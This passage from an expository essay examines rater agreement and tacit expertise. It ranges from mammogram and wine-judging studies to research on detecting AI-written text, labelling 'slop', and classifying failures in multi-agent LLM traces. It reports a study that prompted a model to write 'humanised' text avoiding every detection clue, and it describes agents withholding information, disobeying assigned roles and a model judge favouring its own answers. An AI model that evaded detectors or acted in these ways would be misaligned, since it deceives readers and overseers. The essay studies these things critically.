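A mismatch between the two breasts could not be the whole explanation, because radiologists did just as well with one breast as with two. Breast density also seemed unlikely, because two other radiologists' density ratings had almost no correlation with the half-second impressions, although the researchers allow that a larger study might find a link. Fine detail clearly did matter. When the team removed the coarse structure from the images, *d′* was 0.97, close to the 1.06 for intact images, but it fell to 0.26 when they removed the fine detail instead. So they could narrow down what kind of information the radiologists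 were using, but neither they nor the radiologists could name the feature.

Even if nobody can explain the judgement, it can be checked against what happened to the patient. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a particularly demanding test of this kind. Some of the images were earlier mammograms of women who had been screened as normal but later developed cancer, and these images showed no sign of it even in hindsight. The comparison images came from women who were still free of cancer two years later. If radiologists rate the first group as more abnormal, and the two sets of images are otherwise comparable, then the radiologists are detecting some information about cancer in the images.

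The effect was real but small. Given one image with a current cancer and one normal image, the typical radiologist would rate the cancer image as more abnormal 81% of the time. For old images without a visible sign, the figure was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Twenty of the 23 radiologists did better than guessing on these.

The condition that the images be comparable is easy to break by accident. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found that untrained students rated the mammograms of women who would later develop cancer as more normal than those of healthy women. The researchers noticed that the future patients' breast tissue happened to be less dense, and the students had probably used density as a rough guide. If the future patients' tissue had been denser instead, the students might have appeared to foresee cancer.

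### The same wine three times

A wine judge also awards medals on an overall impression, but no test can confirm the judgement the way a biopsy can confirm a reading of a mammogram. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor and winery owner, therefore tested whether judges were consistent. At the California State Fair, he had judges taste a long series of wines in which three glasses came from the same bottle. In his results, published in the *Journal of Wine Economics* in 2008, only about one judge in ten kept the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold.

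A medal from a judge like that is a poor label, but there may still be something in the wine for judges to detect. The half-second mammograms show why we can't rule this out. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) asked 39 doctors to rate the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 between a typical doctor's two sets of ratings and 0.35 between a typical pair of doctors. Without partial credit, agreement between the doctors fell to 0.11.

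Despite those numbers, the average doctor in both rounds would have rated a cancer image above a normal one more than 70% of the time. The averages of all 39 ratings of each image were almost identical in the two rounds, with a reliability of 0.96 out of a possible 1. Each doctor's ratings contained a weak signal and a lot of noise, and averaging removed most of the noise.

The average score from forty wine judges might be just as stable. But we know the doctors' ratings are related to cancer only because other evidence shows who had it. Without a similar check on wine, a stable average could mean that the judges recognise quality or merely that they share a taste.

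Gandomkar and colleagues also found that the doctors' impressions helped to identify cancers but not to rule them out. Each session contained equal numbers of four kinds of image, so 20 images chosen at random would include about five cancers and five normal cases. The 20 that a doctor rated most abnormal included 11 cancers and two normal cases on average. The 20 rated least abnormal included five cancers and four normal cases, which is about what chance would produce.

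Wine judges have a large vocabulary for explaining their scores, but that may not make them easier to check than radiologists with a bad feeling. In *Observation statements in the social sciences* (1981), the linguist Adrienne Lehrer examined cancer medicine, phonetics, winemaking and psychology, and found evidence in each that specialists with the same theory and vocabulary applied their descriptive words differently. She concluded that the precise use of such words has to be taught and supervised rather than assumed. Two raters of the candle answer could both write "too flattering" when one means that it has too many compliments and the other means that its warning is too weak.

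One way to test a description is to see whether somebody else can use it. In *Let's talk about faces*, pairs of people with one photograph each had to decide, by talking, whether the two photographs showed the same face. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% less often than people who could see both photographs. The extra mistakes came when the photographs showed different faces. This may be because hearing a feature described made people more likely to find it in their own photograph.

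### Does describing a pattern spoil it?

Polanyi thought that attending to the parts of a skill could damage it. His simplest example is repeating the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, until the meaning fades. If the same thing happens when people describe what they see, asking raters for their reasons could make their labels worse.

*Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the best-known evidence for this, a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler. Participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Half then described the robber, while the other half listed American states and their capitals. When everyone tried to pick out the robber from eight photographs, those who had described him did 25% worse. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

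Later studies suggested that the effect might be much smaller, so many laboratories repeated the experiment together. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that people who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4% less likely to identify him. Among those who waited 20 minutes before describing him, the figure was 16%. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, took the results as unequivocal evidence that verbal overshadowing exists. He was right, but the effect is hard to apply to a new situation because its size varied fourfold with the timing.

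Labelling is very different because a witness has to remember the robber's face, while a rater usually has the AI's answer on the screen. The face-matching study is slightly closer to labelling, since its participants compared photographs side by side. They did a little worse after they had been describing faces, though they may just have been tired.

The newcomers who learned to sex chicks improved when they concentrated on a single detail, but they had no existing skill to disrupt, so their improvement may not count against Polanyi. Words may well help people who don't know where to look and hinder people who already recognise the whole. Biederman and Shiffrar didn't test whether their instruction sheet made the professionals better or worse. Until someone does a similar test with labelling, a sensible precaution is to have raters record each label before explaining it.

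### Testing a rater who cannot explain

The easiest test is to give the rater some items a second time without telling them. In the mammogram study, the researchers shuffled the images and waited at least a month between rounds so that the doctors would forget their earlier ratings. This works less well with text. A rater may remember the woman with the candles for years, and look consistent only because they are repeating their earlier answer from memory. A project should not rely on single labels from a rater who fails the test, though the average of several such raters' labels may still be useful.

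Another test is to compare the rater with people who learned elsewhere. Most of the 2016 experiments used radiologists from the north of England, but one used a group in Houston. With intact images from the same set, the English group's *d′* was 1.14 and the Houston group's was 1.06. Australian and New Zealand specialists also beat chance in Brennan's study, so the ability is unlikely to be one hospital's habit. These comparisons don't show that the groups flagged the same images, which people running a labelling project would also want to know. Agreement among American chick sexers would be weaker evidence, because the schools that trained them grew out of a demonstration by a Japanese delegation in 1934.

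A project can also try to train a newcomer with examples alone. Short explanations, which worked well for chicks, seem to do little for mammograms. The students in Raat and colleagues' 2021 study had seen a presentation on common signs of abnormality, but overall they performed no better than chance, even with unlimited time. In the 2023 study, 15 people without medical training practised for nine sessions and were told only which category each mammogram belonged to. Twelve of them then did better on every kind of abnormal image, including those with no visible lesion, but the improvement had largely faded a week later. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports a similar result with tissue samples, where 20 newcomers beat chance on half-second images after brief training.

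The source of the labels determines what this test shows. In the 2023 mammogram study, the labels came from what was known about the patients, so the newcomers' success is evidence that the images contain a signal of cancer. If the labels had come from an expert's impressions, success would show only that the expert was responding to something consistent, which for a wine judge might be a preference for sweetness.

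The newcomer can even be a computer program. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* argues that software can predict radiologists' first impressions from measurements of the image. Such software might eventually help to name the feature that radiologists can't describe, as happened with the bulging bead. But like the foraminifera classifier, it only predicts what the experts will answer.

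An external check is more useful than any of these tests, and it doesn't have to cover every item. Chick sexers, for example, cut open only the doubtful chicks. Judgements such as "well written" have no such check, so repeats, outsiders and newcomers may be the only tests available. People who claim to recognise a chatbot's prose at sight are easier to test, because a researcher can give them texts whose authors are known to the researcher.

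## Telling AI-written text from human text

If researchers have an AI system write half of a set of texts, they know where each text came from and can mark a reader's verdict right or wrong. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, used this external check to test how well people recognise AI prose. They took 150 articles from eight American publications and had language models write another 150 from the same titles and subtitles. Readers hired through a freelancing site judged the articles in batches of 60, half of them human-written, and were not told which verdicts were wrong. For each article, they gave a verdict, a confidence score and a paragraph of explanation, and highlighted the passages that had swayed them.

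Nine people read the first batch of articles. Four of them never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The other five regularly used models for writing and editing, and they flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones.

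Russell and colleagues chose the five partly for their scores, although the study's title suggests that frequent users in general have this ability. They began with one frequent user who scored almost perfectly, then tried ten more people with similar backgrounds. Five of the ten passed a short test on difficult articles, and four of those then labelled at least 54 of the 60 articles in the first batch correctly. The first batch therefore overstates the accuracy of the "experts", as the study calls them, and only the other four batches test it independently of the selection.

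### Five experts and their majority vote

The table gives the average results of the five experts and the result of their majority vote.

| Source of the 30 AI articles | AI articles missed | Human articles wrongly flagged | Majority's mistakes, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 10% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 5% | 4% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 21% | 3% | 1 |
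| o1-pro, "humanised" | 26% | 7% | 0 |

For the third batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence, which made them no harder for the experts to detect. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert to list the clues they looked for, combined the lists into a guide, and told o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model, to write articles that avoided every clue in it.

One expert caused most of the decline in the last two rows. This person missed 25 of the 30 plain o1-pro articles and all 30 of the humanised ones. The other four missed 5% of the plain articles and 7.5% of the humanised ones, close to the 6% they missed in the first batch.

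Over all 300 articles, the five experts made 12, 13, 15, 36 and 64 mistakes, while their majority vote was wrong only once. The vote did better because the experts rarely made the same mistake. In the humanised batch, one expert was wrong about every AI article, so the majority would have been wrong about any that two others also missed. Three of the others made nine misses between them, but the majority was right about every AI article in the batch, so those misses must have been on nine different articles. If the experts' mistakes had been independent within each batch, the majority would have been wrong on about 1.3 of the 300 articles on average. One mistake is too few to prove independence, but strongly correlated errors would probably have produced several.

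Individual experts were less reliable. On average, they wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human-written articles, which would be alarming if a teacher used a single expert to check students' essays.

Because we know whether a human or an AI wrote each article, we can also see how poorly agreement measures accuracy here. One expert labelled all 60 articles in the humanised batch correctly, and another called 59 of them human. The two agreed on 29 articles, giving a kappa of −0.03. Without an answer key, we could tell from their labels that something was badly wrong, but not that one rater was perfect. Five readers like the second would have agreed on nearly every article while being wrong about half of them.

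### What the experts noticed

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned. Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53% of explanations. The experts had learned that the models overused particular words, such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 36%, often because an article kept listing examples in threes or used the pattern "not only … but also". About a fifth of explanations mentioned quotations, which in AI articles tended to sound like the surrounding text and like one another.

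The nonexperts' theories about AI-written text were often wrong. They took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models do.

The experts also differed in what they noticed. Only one spotted that the models kept reusing the same names for people, although "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another focused on whether quotations sounded natural, and another on how well the article flowed. The people who sorted Amazonian birds had all relied on the same features, so their agreement had less independent support than the experts' did. The majority vote probably worked so well because the experts used different clues.

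A clue can stop working when the model changes. The expert who mistook o1-pro's writing for human writing had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro's writing contained both. Another expert, who relied heavily on overused words and had never used Claude, missed 20% of Claude's articles and flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch as AI-written. But three others who had never used Claude missed at most one of its articles, so familiarity with the model wasn't essential.

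### Giving the guide to a model

The experts may have been wrong about how they decided, like the people in Polanyi's example of the electric shocks. Russell and colleagues' guide offers a way to test the experts' reasons. If the guide contains most of their skill, someone else should be able to use it. Russell and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o and to o1, a relative of o1-pro, and compared the models' verdicts with and without it. The totals below are sums over the five batches.

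| | AI articles caught, out of 150 | Human articles wrongly flagged, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 107 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only, with guide | 114 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, verdict and explanation | 63 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, verdict and explanation, with guide | 117 | 15 |
| o1, verdict only | 95 | 8 |
| o1, verdict only, with guide | 70 | 0 |
| o1, verdict and explanation | 81 | 6 |
| o1, verdict and explanation, with guide | 68 | 0 |
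| Majority of the experts | 149 | 0 |

Without the guide, GPT-4o caught 107 AI articles when it gave only a verdict and 63 when it also had to give reasons. The guide nearly doubled the number it caught when giving reasons, but most of this gain only made up for the drop caused by requiring an explanation. The guide made o1 less likely to label articles as AI-written, so it mislabelled no human-written articles but missed more than half of the AI articles.

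The humanised articles account for much of the gap between the models and the experts. With the guide, GPT-4o detected only one of the 30, and o1 detected none. The guide had little chance of working because o1-pro had used it to decide what to avoid, so these results don't prove that the experts knew more than they had written down. The experts still noticed clues, such as how often the articles gave people titles like "Dr." and "Prof." Either the guide was incomplete, or o1-pro had left in some of what it was supposed to avoid and the experts were better than the models at spotting it.

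The plain o1-pro articles are a fairer test. GPT-4o with an explanation caught five of these 30 articles without the guide and 26 with it, close to the majority's 29. Much of the skill can therefore be put into written instructions, at least for a reader able to use them. The same guide reduced o1's score on these articles from six to two. The instruction sheet for sexing chicks had the same limitation. Giving the guide to the four nonexperts would have been closer to the chick experiment, and would have shown whether people can learn the skill by reading.

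People have since written other guides, including a list of signs on Wikipedia. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) catalogues the reasons people give when they identify AI writing in practice. Many of these reasons cite entries from the Wikipedia list, such as those on dashes and vocabulary. Other reasons are circular, such as "LLM-like language" (LLM stands for large language model). Someone who gives that reason may have noticed something real, but nobody else can check it or learn from it.

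### Readers and detectors in 2026

Most readers still can't tell AI text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human articles from those of any of the six models tested. People who claimed more expertise were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.35). They also report that accuracy falls after about 30 articles, but participants judged only about two each on average, so this finding must rest on a small minority.

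Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic work and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another, surgeons could not tell whether a person or an AI had written applicants' personal statements.

These results don't show that Russell's experts have lost their skill, because ordinary readers failed in that study too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) sensibly concludes that ability appears to depend on the reader. It mentions training that raised accuracy only to about 55% on text from GPT-3, an early model. Feedback after each attempt, which is roughly how chick sexers learned, may work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Czech speakers compared pairs of texts, and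 those told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate and better at judging their own ability.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use AI to answer online surveys, reports a more encouraging result for human readers. Two raters independently marked the answers they thought were AI-generated, and their agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. The raters passed 11 participants whom other checks for AI use had flagged, and suspected six whom those checks had not. Neither method was certain to be right, so some of these mismatches may have been errors in the other checks. The researchers thought the raters did well mainly because participants had made little effort to hide their use of AI, and they called human perception a reasonable guide "if only for the moment".

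Models have improved at this task much faster than people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it, without telling them what signs to look for. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. On a sample of 860 texts, accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the texts came from public collections that the models might have seen in training, but accuracy on newer stories was at most 3.4% lower. Current AI prose therefore still contains signs of its origin, and an experienced human reader may be able to notice some of them. This is indirect evidence about human readers, and it would be better to repeat Russell's test with current models.

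The models' explanations in that study matched earlier findings about AI writing. Explanations from different models largely cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way. A panel of models might therefore share more mistakes than Russell's five experts did, even if each model is more accurate than a typical person.

The reasons models gave did not always decide their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for entirely human-written texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before language models existed. But the dates seem not to have decided these verdicts, because when Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 texts with 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

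Outside an experiment, a text's true author may be unknown. In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of a short story prize of using AI, and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude for its opinion. Desai and colleagues could not verify who wrote the 1,000 recent news articles they studied, so they used Pangram's verdicts as the reference label. The leading models matched those verdicts 93 to 98% of the time. One Google model flagged as AI-written about four of the 812 articles that Pangram had labelled human, and these could have been the model's false alarms or AI articles that Pangram had missed.

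Even when everyone agrees on how a text was produced, its label can depend on the definition used. Some of the collections count human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, including versions in which the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold.

### Slop

"Slop" is a name for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI, such as an article that takes five paragraphs to say almost nothing. A text's author cannot settle whether it is slop, because people can write badly too and AI text isn't always bad. To find out what the word means, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, surveyed 19 people who worked in language research, writing, philosophy and related fields. They reduced the answers to seven categories of fault:

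| Theme | Categories |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Density (how much the text says for its length), relevance |
| Quality of the information | Factuality, bias (including a missing point of view where the text needs one) |
| Style | Structure (repetition and formulas), coherence, tone |

Three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, used these categories to label news articles from Russell's collection and short AI answers to search queries. They first decided whether the whole text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each a category. All three read the same 45 articles and ten answers, so Shaib and colleagues could compare their labels.

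| Pair of editors | Kappa on the overall verdict | Overlap between marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| First and third | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Second and third | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The editors agreed on the overall verdict about as often as chance would predict. On average, they called 36% of the texts slop. If each editor had used that rate, their kappas would mean that pairs agreed on 48% to 59% of texts. Shaib and colleagues suggest that kappa looks poor because slop was uncommon, but 36% is not very uncommon, and Gwet's AC1, which they prefer here, is also only 0.07 to 0.21. On the news articles alone, one pair reached a kappa of 0.29, but with 45 articles that could easily be luck.

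The overlap between marked passages looks much better, but Shaib and colleagues did not correct it for chance. The third editor marked about ten passages per text, compared with five for the first and three for the second, and marking more passages makes chance overlap more likely. The calculation also counts two editors as matching perfectly when neither marked anything in a text. This may have helped the first two editors, who marked the fewest passages, reach the highest overlap.

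Some of the contrast is probably real, because the editors could agree about a fault and disagree about how much it mattered. In the news articles, the first editor's verdicts were associated with several faults, including irrelevance, factual errors and too little information for the length. Only too little information for the length clearly predicted the second editor's verdicts, and none of these faults clearly predicted the third's. Similarly, both raters of the candle answer saw that the warning was late and weak, but they disagreed about how much this mattered.

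Shaib and colleagues also gave the written definitions to three models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5. The models labelled only 3 to 8% of texts as slop, which shows that they applied a much stricter standard than the editors. Their kappas with the human labels were close to zero, but this is less informative because another editor would have scored little higher.

Many of the news articles were the same ones whose authorship Russell's experts had identified almost perfectly. Some of the difference must come from the question asked, but the two studies also selected their raters differently. Russell and colleagues could drop candidates who did badly against the answer key. Shaib and colleagues had no key to show whose idea of slop was right, and chose three of their five trial editors for availability and the quality of their work.

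### Naming a difference between models

Users who have spent a long time with several chatbots often feel they can tell them apart by style. The system in *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is designed to turn such impressions into measurable differences. The paper defines a "vibe" as a scale on which two answers to the same prompt can differ, such as from formal to friendly. The researchers wanted scales that judges would apply consistently, that would separate the two models, and that users' preferences would depend on.

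GPT-4o first reads small batches of paired answers and proposes scales. Two other AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then decide which answer in each new pair is higher on each scale. They see every pair twice with the order reversed, and if a judge's choice depends on the order, the system records a tie. For each scale, the separation score is

(pairs where model A is higher − pairs where model B is higher) / all pairs

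VibeCheck drops a scale if the kappa between the judges is below 0.2 or the separation score is below 0.05. Both thresholds are low. If one model is friendlier on 40 prompts, the other is friendlier on 30, and they tie on 30 more, the separation score for friendliness is 0.10, which is high enough to pass the separation threshold. VibeCheck then checks how well the remaining scales together predict which answers users prefer, but it doesn't drop individual scales for failing to predict preferences.

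Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Llama's answers were funnier and more conversational, used more bold and italics, and commented less on ethics. Scales measuring traits like these identified which model had written an answer about 80% of the time, but predicted users' choices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

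Knowing which model wrote each answer is a useful external check on a scale, because it doesn't depend on the AI judges. But it shows only that the scale tracks some difference between the models, which may not be the difference the scale is named for. The AI judges can also be unreliable on simple questions. Their kappa was only 0.32 on which answer used more personal pronouns, even though anyone could settle that by counting.

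In a comparison of GPT-4o and Llama-405b on mathematics problems, two models, including GPT-4o itself, supplied the preferences. GPT-4o therefore helped judge its own answers, which won 76% of the comparisons. This could reflect better explanations or merely GPT-4o's bias toward its own style.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with a list of differences that human readers had found between people's answers and ChatGPT's. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT stuck closely to the literal question and sometimes made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-4o, which proposed the scales, has the same weaknesses.

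## Classifying failures in the records of AI agents

The copy-editors who judged slop had seven categories and texts short enough to read in one sitting. Developers who want to know why an AI agent failed may have no set categories and much longer texts to read. An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to run code or change a database, and chooses each step based on the last. The record of its steps, called a log, transcript or trace, can run to thousands of lines.

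In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed categories of failure from such records, without a preset list. They studied systems in which several agents share a task. In ChatDev, for instance, agents play the staff of a software company and pass work from design to coding to testing. ChatDev produced a correct program in only a third of its tests, and a system like that is hard to fix without knowing what usually goes wrong.

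An example from Cemri and colleagues shows how difficult the labelling is. A supervisor agent instructs a phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent looks up the app's documentation, which gives the username as a phone number, but tries the email address anyway. When the login fails, it asks the supervisor for the correct details without mentioning phone numbers. The supervisor doesn't ask what kind of username is needed, and after several more attempts the task fails. Cemri and colleagues use this as an example of "information withholding", but they add that the supervisor failed to seek clarification. That is a separate category in their scheme, so a careful rater could mark either one or both.

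### Building the categories

The team used grounded theory, a research method from the 1960s in which researchers develop categories from their material instead of starting with a list. Raters read traces, gave each problem they noticed a short label of their own, and compared each new label with the existing ones. They stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of problem, after reading more than 150 traces from five systems. They grouped the labels into a first draft of the scheme.

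The six raters each spent a little over 20 hours on the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. Even if they divided 150 traces equally, they had about 50 minutes for each one, which means reading five lines a second. Much of a trace is probably repetitive, but nobody can have read every line closely. This affects agreement, because two raters who both skim the middle of a trace will agree that nothing went wrong there.

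Three raters then tested the draft by separately labelling five traces. Their kappa was 0.24. They met and rewrote definitions, and split, merged, added and deleted categories, until all three agreed on which failures each trace contained. They drew five new traces for each of the next two rounds to avoid testing the scheme on traces they had just used to revise it.

| Test | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Round 1, with the first draft | 0.24 |
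| Round 2, after the revision | 0.92 |
| Round 3 | 0.84 |
| Two systems not used to develop the scheme | 0.79 |

The final scheme has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: problems with the specification of the task or system, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. The paper reports a headline kappa of 0.88 from 15 traces, but 0.88 is exactly the average of rounds 2 and 3. The average of all three rounds is 0.67. Leaving out round 1 is reasonable, since it tested a draft that the team abandoned, but that leaves only ten traces as evidence for the final scheme.

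With 14 kinds of failure, five traces give each rater 70 yes-or-no decisions. If about a fifth of the answers are "yes", a kappa of 0.92 means two raters differed on about two of the 70, and 0.84 means they differed on about four. The drop between the rounds could easily be due to chance. The further drop to 0.79 could be too, depending on how many traces that test used.

The test also provides little evidence about agreement on the rarer failures. The published frequencies for the whole collection correspond to 601 failures in a little over 200 traces, or about three per trace. Only one of the 601 was an agent ignoring another agent's input, and three were agents disobeying their assigned roles. At that rate, the ten traces of rounds 2 and 3 would contain about 30 failures, so they probably included neither kind. Raters who agreed perfectly that a failure was absent from those traces could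 still disagree about whether it was present in others.

### Taught to agree

The raters labelled separately in every round. But before round 2 they had argued over the same five traces until they agreed on everything, and across the three rounds they spent about ten hours settling disagreements. Of the four figures, only the 0.24 comes from before those discussions, so it is the closest to measuring how much the raters agreed without discussion, although the draft's poor definitions probably lowered it.

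The later kappas are still useful. Because the traces were new, the raters can't have been repeating remembered answers, so they must have learned distinctions that they could apply to new traces. A developer needs such distinctions to compare one version of a system with the next, though the kappas don't show that the distinctions are the right ones.

The raters could also change the categories when they disagreed. The team left out inefficiency, for example, to keep the scheme focused on correctness. In one trace, two agents exchanged ten rounds of messages to fetch ten songs one at a time, although a single request could have fetched them all. Nothing suggests that the team dropped inefficiency because it was hard to agree on, but a team that is free to delete categories can raise its kappa by deleting the ones that raters find hard to agree on.

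A test with new raters would show how much of the agreement comes from the written definitions. After ten hours of discussion, the three original raters also remembered how they had settled particular cases, such as whether a vague reply counts as withholding information. New raters would have only the definitions. If three of them reached about 0.8 on new traces, the written scheme would be enough for other teams to use. If they reached 0.4, most of the agreement would depend on what the original raters had told one another, and another laboratory's failure counts would not be comparable with theirs. The 0.79 doesn't show this, because that test changed the systems and the tasks, and the paper doesn't mention any new raters.

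New annotators using the same codebook would still be applying someone else's categories. A second team would have to read the same traces and build its own scheme to test whether the categories reflect something that careful readers notice independently. Berlin's comparison of Tzeltal and Hanunóo plant names was similar, since neither people had learned the other's system.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later classification, gives only a hint of how that might turn out. It covers agents that each keep their own private records. It matches its categories only approximately to those of Cemri and colleagues, and some have no counterpart. Three of the older categories can't occur when agents don't share a process, including step repetition, the most common failure in the 2025 study at 17%. The comparison shows that a list of failures depends on which systems people study,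 and no level of agreement between the original raters could have revealed that. The later classification isn't an independent replication, because its makers knew the earlier scheme and studied different systems.

### An AI judge as a newcomer

Labelling by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label the remaining records. They gave it the 14 definitions, with or without worked examples, and compared its labels with the raters' labels from round 3.

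| | Accuracy | Share of failures found | Share of reported failures that were right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because failures made up only about 16% of the decisions, calculated from the table. A judge that never reported a failure would have been right 84% of the time. Kappa allows for this imbalance, but round 3 had only five traces, with 70 decisions and about 11 failures at that rate. On that estimate, the examples improved the judge's labels on only three or four decisions.

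The only rater in the study that took no part in the meetings was o1. Its kappa was 0.58 with definitions alone and 0.77 with examples added, compared with 0.84 between the human raters. This suggests that the definitions leave out something the human raters knew and that examples can convey part of it. However, o1 may also have scored lower because it was bad at following very long transcripts. Testing a few human raters who had not attended the meetings would help to separate the two explanations.

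The team accepted o1, when given examples, as a reliable judge and had it label the remaining traces. The published frequencies of the 14 failure types therefore depend heavily on o1's labels, and agreement between human annotators was measured on only a small part of the collection.

Some labels can be tested without raters. ChatDev was asked to write a standard version of Wordle, a game in which the five-letter word changes daily, but its program drew on a small fixed list of words. A rater might blame the system for not following the request or the request for being too vague. When the team rewrote the request to rule out a fixed list, ChatDev produced one again, which supports blaming the system. The team also added another checking step to ChatDev, which raised its success rate by 15.6 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for the "poor checking" labels, because an extra check might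 help regardless of what caused the failures.

### Ninety scientific questions

A detailed codebook doesn't guarantee agreement between people who have never discussed it. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) studied whether AI systems can think of good research questions. The systems worked from astronomy papers published before a cut-off date, such as the end of 2020. A judge then used later papers to label each question as answered, partially addressed, posed by other scientists but still open, or not addressed. A second label recorded whether later work had supported or refuted the question's premise.

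To check these labels, Mao had five language models and two human raters label the same 90 questions from the abstracts of later papers. One human rater was a non-expert who had helped produce one of the sets of questions being tested. The other was a professional annotation team, counted as one rater. Neither knew which system had produced a question or how the models had labelled it. Mao paid the team a fixed fee and publicly promised not to adjust any label to improve agreement with a model.

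| Raters | Kappa on what became of the question |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| The professionals and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The non-expert and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The human raters gave the same label only a little over 40% of the time, even though they had worked examples and rules to apply in a set order. The human kappa on the premise was also 0.17. Sampling error can't explain agreement this low, since the usual 95% interval around 0.17 reaches only about 0.32.

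It is fairer to compare Mao's 0.17 with the 0.24 for agent failures than with the 0.88, because 0.17 and 0.24 both come from people applying a scheme before they had settled their disagreements about it. Mao's raters might have reached a high kappa if they had then held meetings, as the raters in the agent-failure study did.

The definitions may explain some of the disagreement. A question counts as "answered" if later evidence "substantially" answers it, and as "partially addressed" if there is important progress but the core of the question remains open. The rules specify which label to consider first, but not how much evidence is substantial. Mao thinks the raters differed partly in how sceptical they were. The non-expert called only nine questions "not addressed", while the professionals gave 24 that label. But both used "answered" 33 times, according to the paper's counts, so they must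 often have applied it to different questions, which a difference in thresholds alone can't explain.

Mao concluded that no judge, human or machine, could be validated on these labels, because the two candidates for the reference label contradicted each other on most questions. Where the two humans differed, a judge could match at most one of them, so even the best possible judge would match them only about 71% of the time on average. A judge that copied the non-expert perfectly would have had a kappa of 0.17 with the professionals, as low as the worst of the five models. Scores on these labels, low or high, therefore can't show whether the models are good judges. The agreement of 0.60 between the two newest models can't serve as a reference either, because neither model's labels had been shown to be right.

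Mao blames the categories for this, which goes a little further than the evidence. With only one non-expert and one professional team, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the categories and how much from the non-expert, who agreed with nobody. A second professional team would help separate the two. Either way, a project that has only these labels has no standard to score a judge against.

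Another of Mao's tests shows how raters can ignore a written definition. GPT-4.1, the judge used in the main study, labelled the 90 questions again with neutral codes such as "L1" in place of the label names and the definitions unchanged. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when Mao reran the original instructions. It never used the code for "posed but open". The model had evidently relied partly on the names themselves. People may do the same with a name like "sycophantic", even if the codebook defines it carefully.

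Unreliable labels may still support comparisons. Mao found that questions built around a conflict between two published results were answered more often than questions a model had made up by itself. This held with three different judges, with three ties and no reversals across 12 comparisons. The result is reassuring unless the judges share a preference for one style of question, which they might, because a question that names a particular planet and offers two possible answers is easier to label as answered. Mao now proposes using fewer labels, with conditions that raters can check, and measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge.

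### When agreement rises and kappa doesn't

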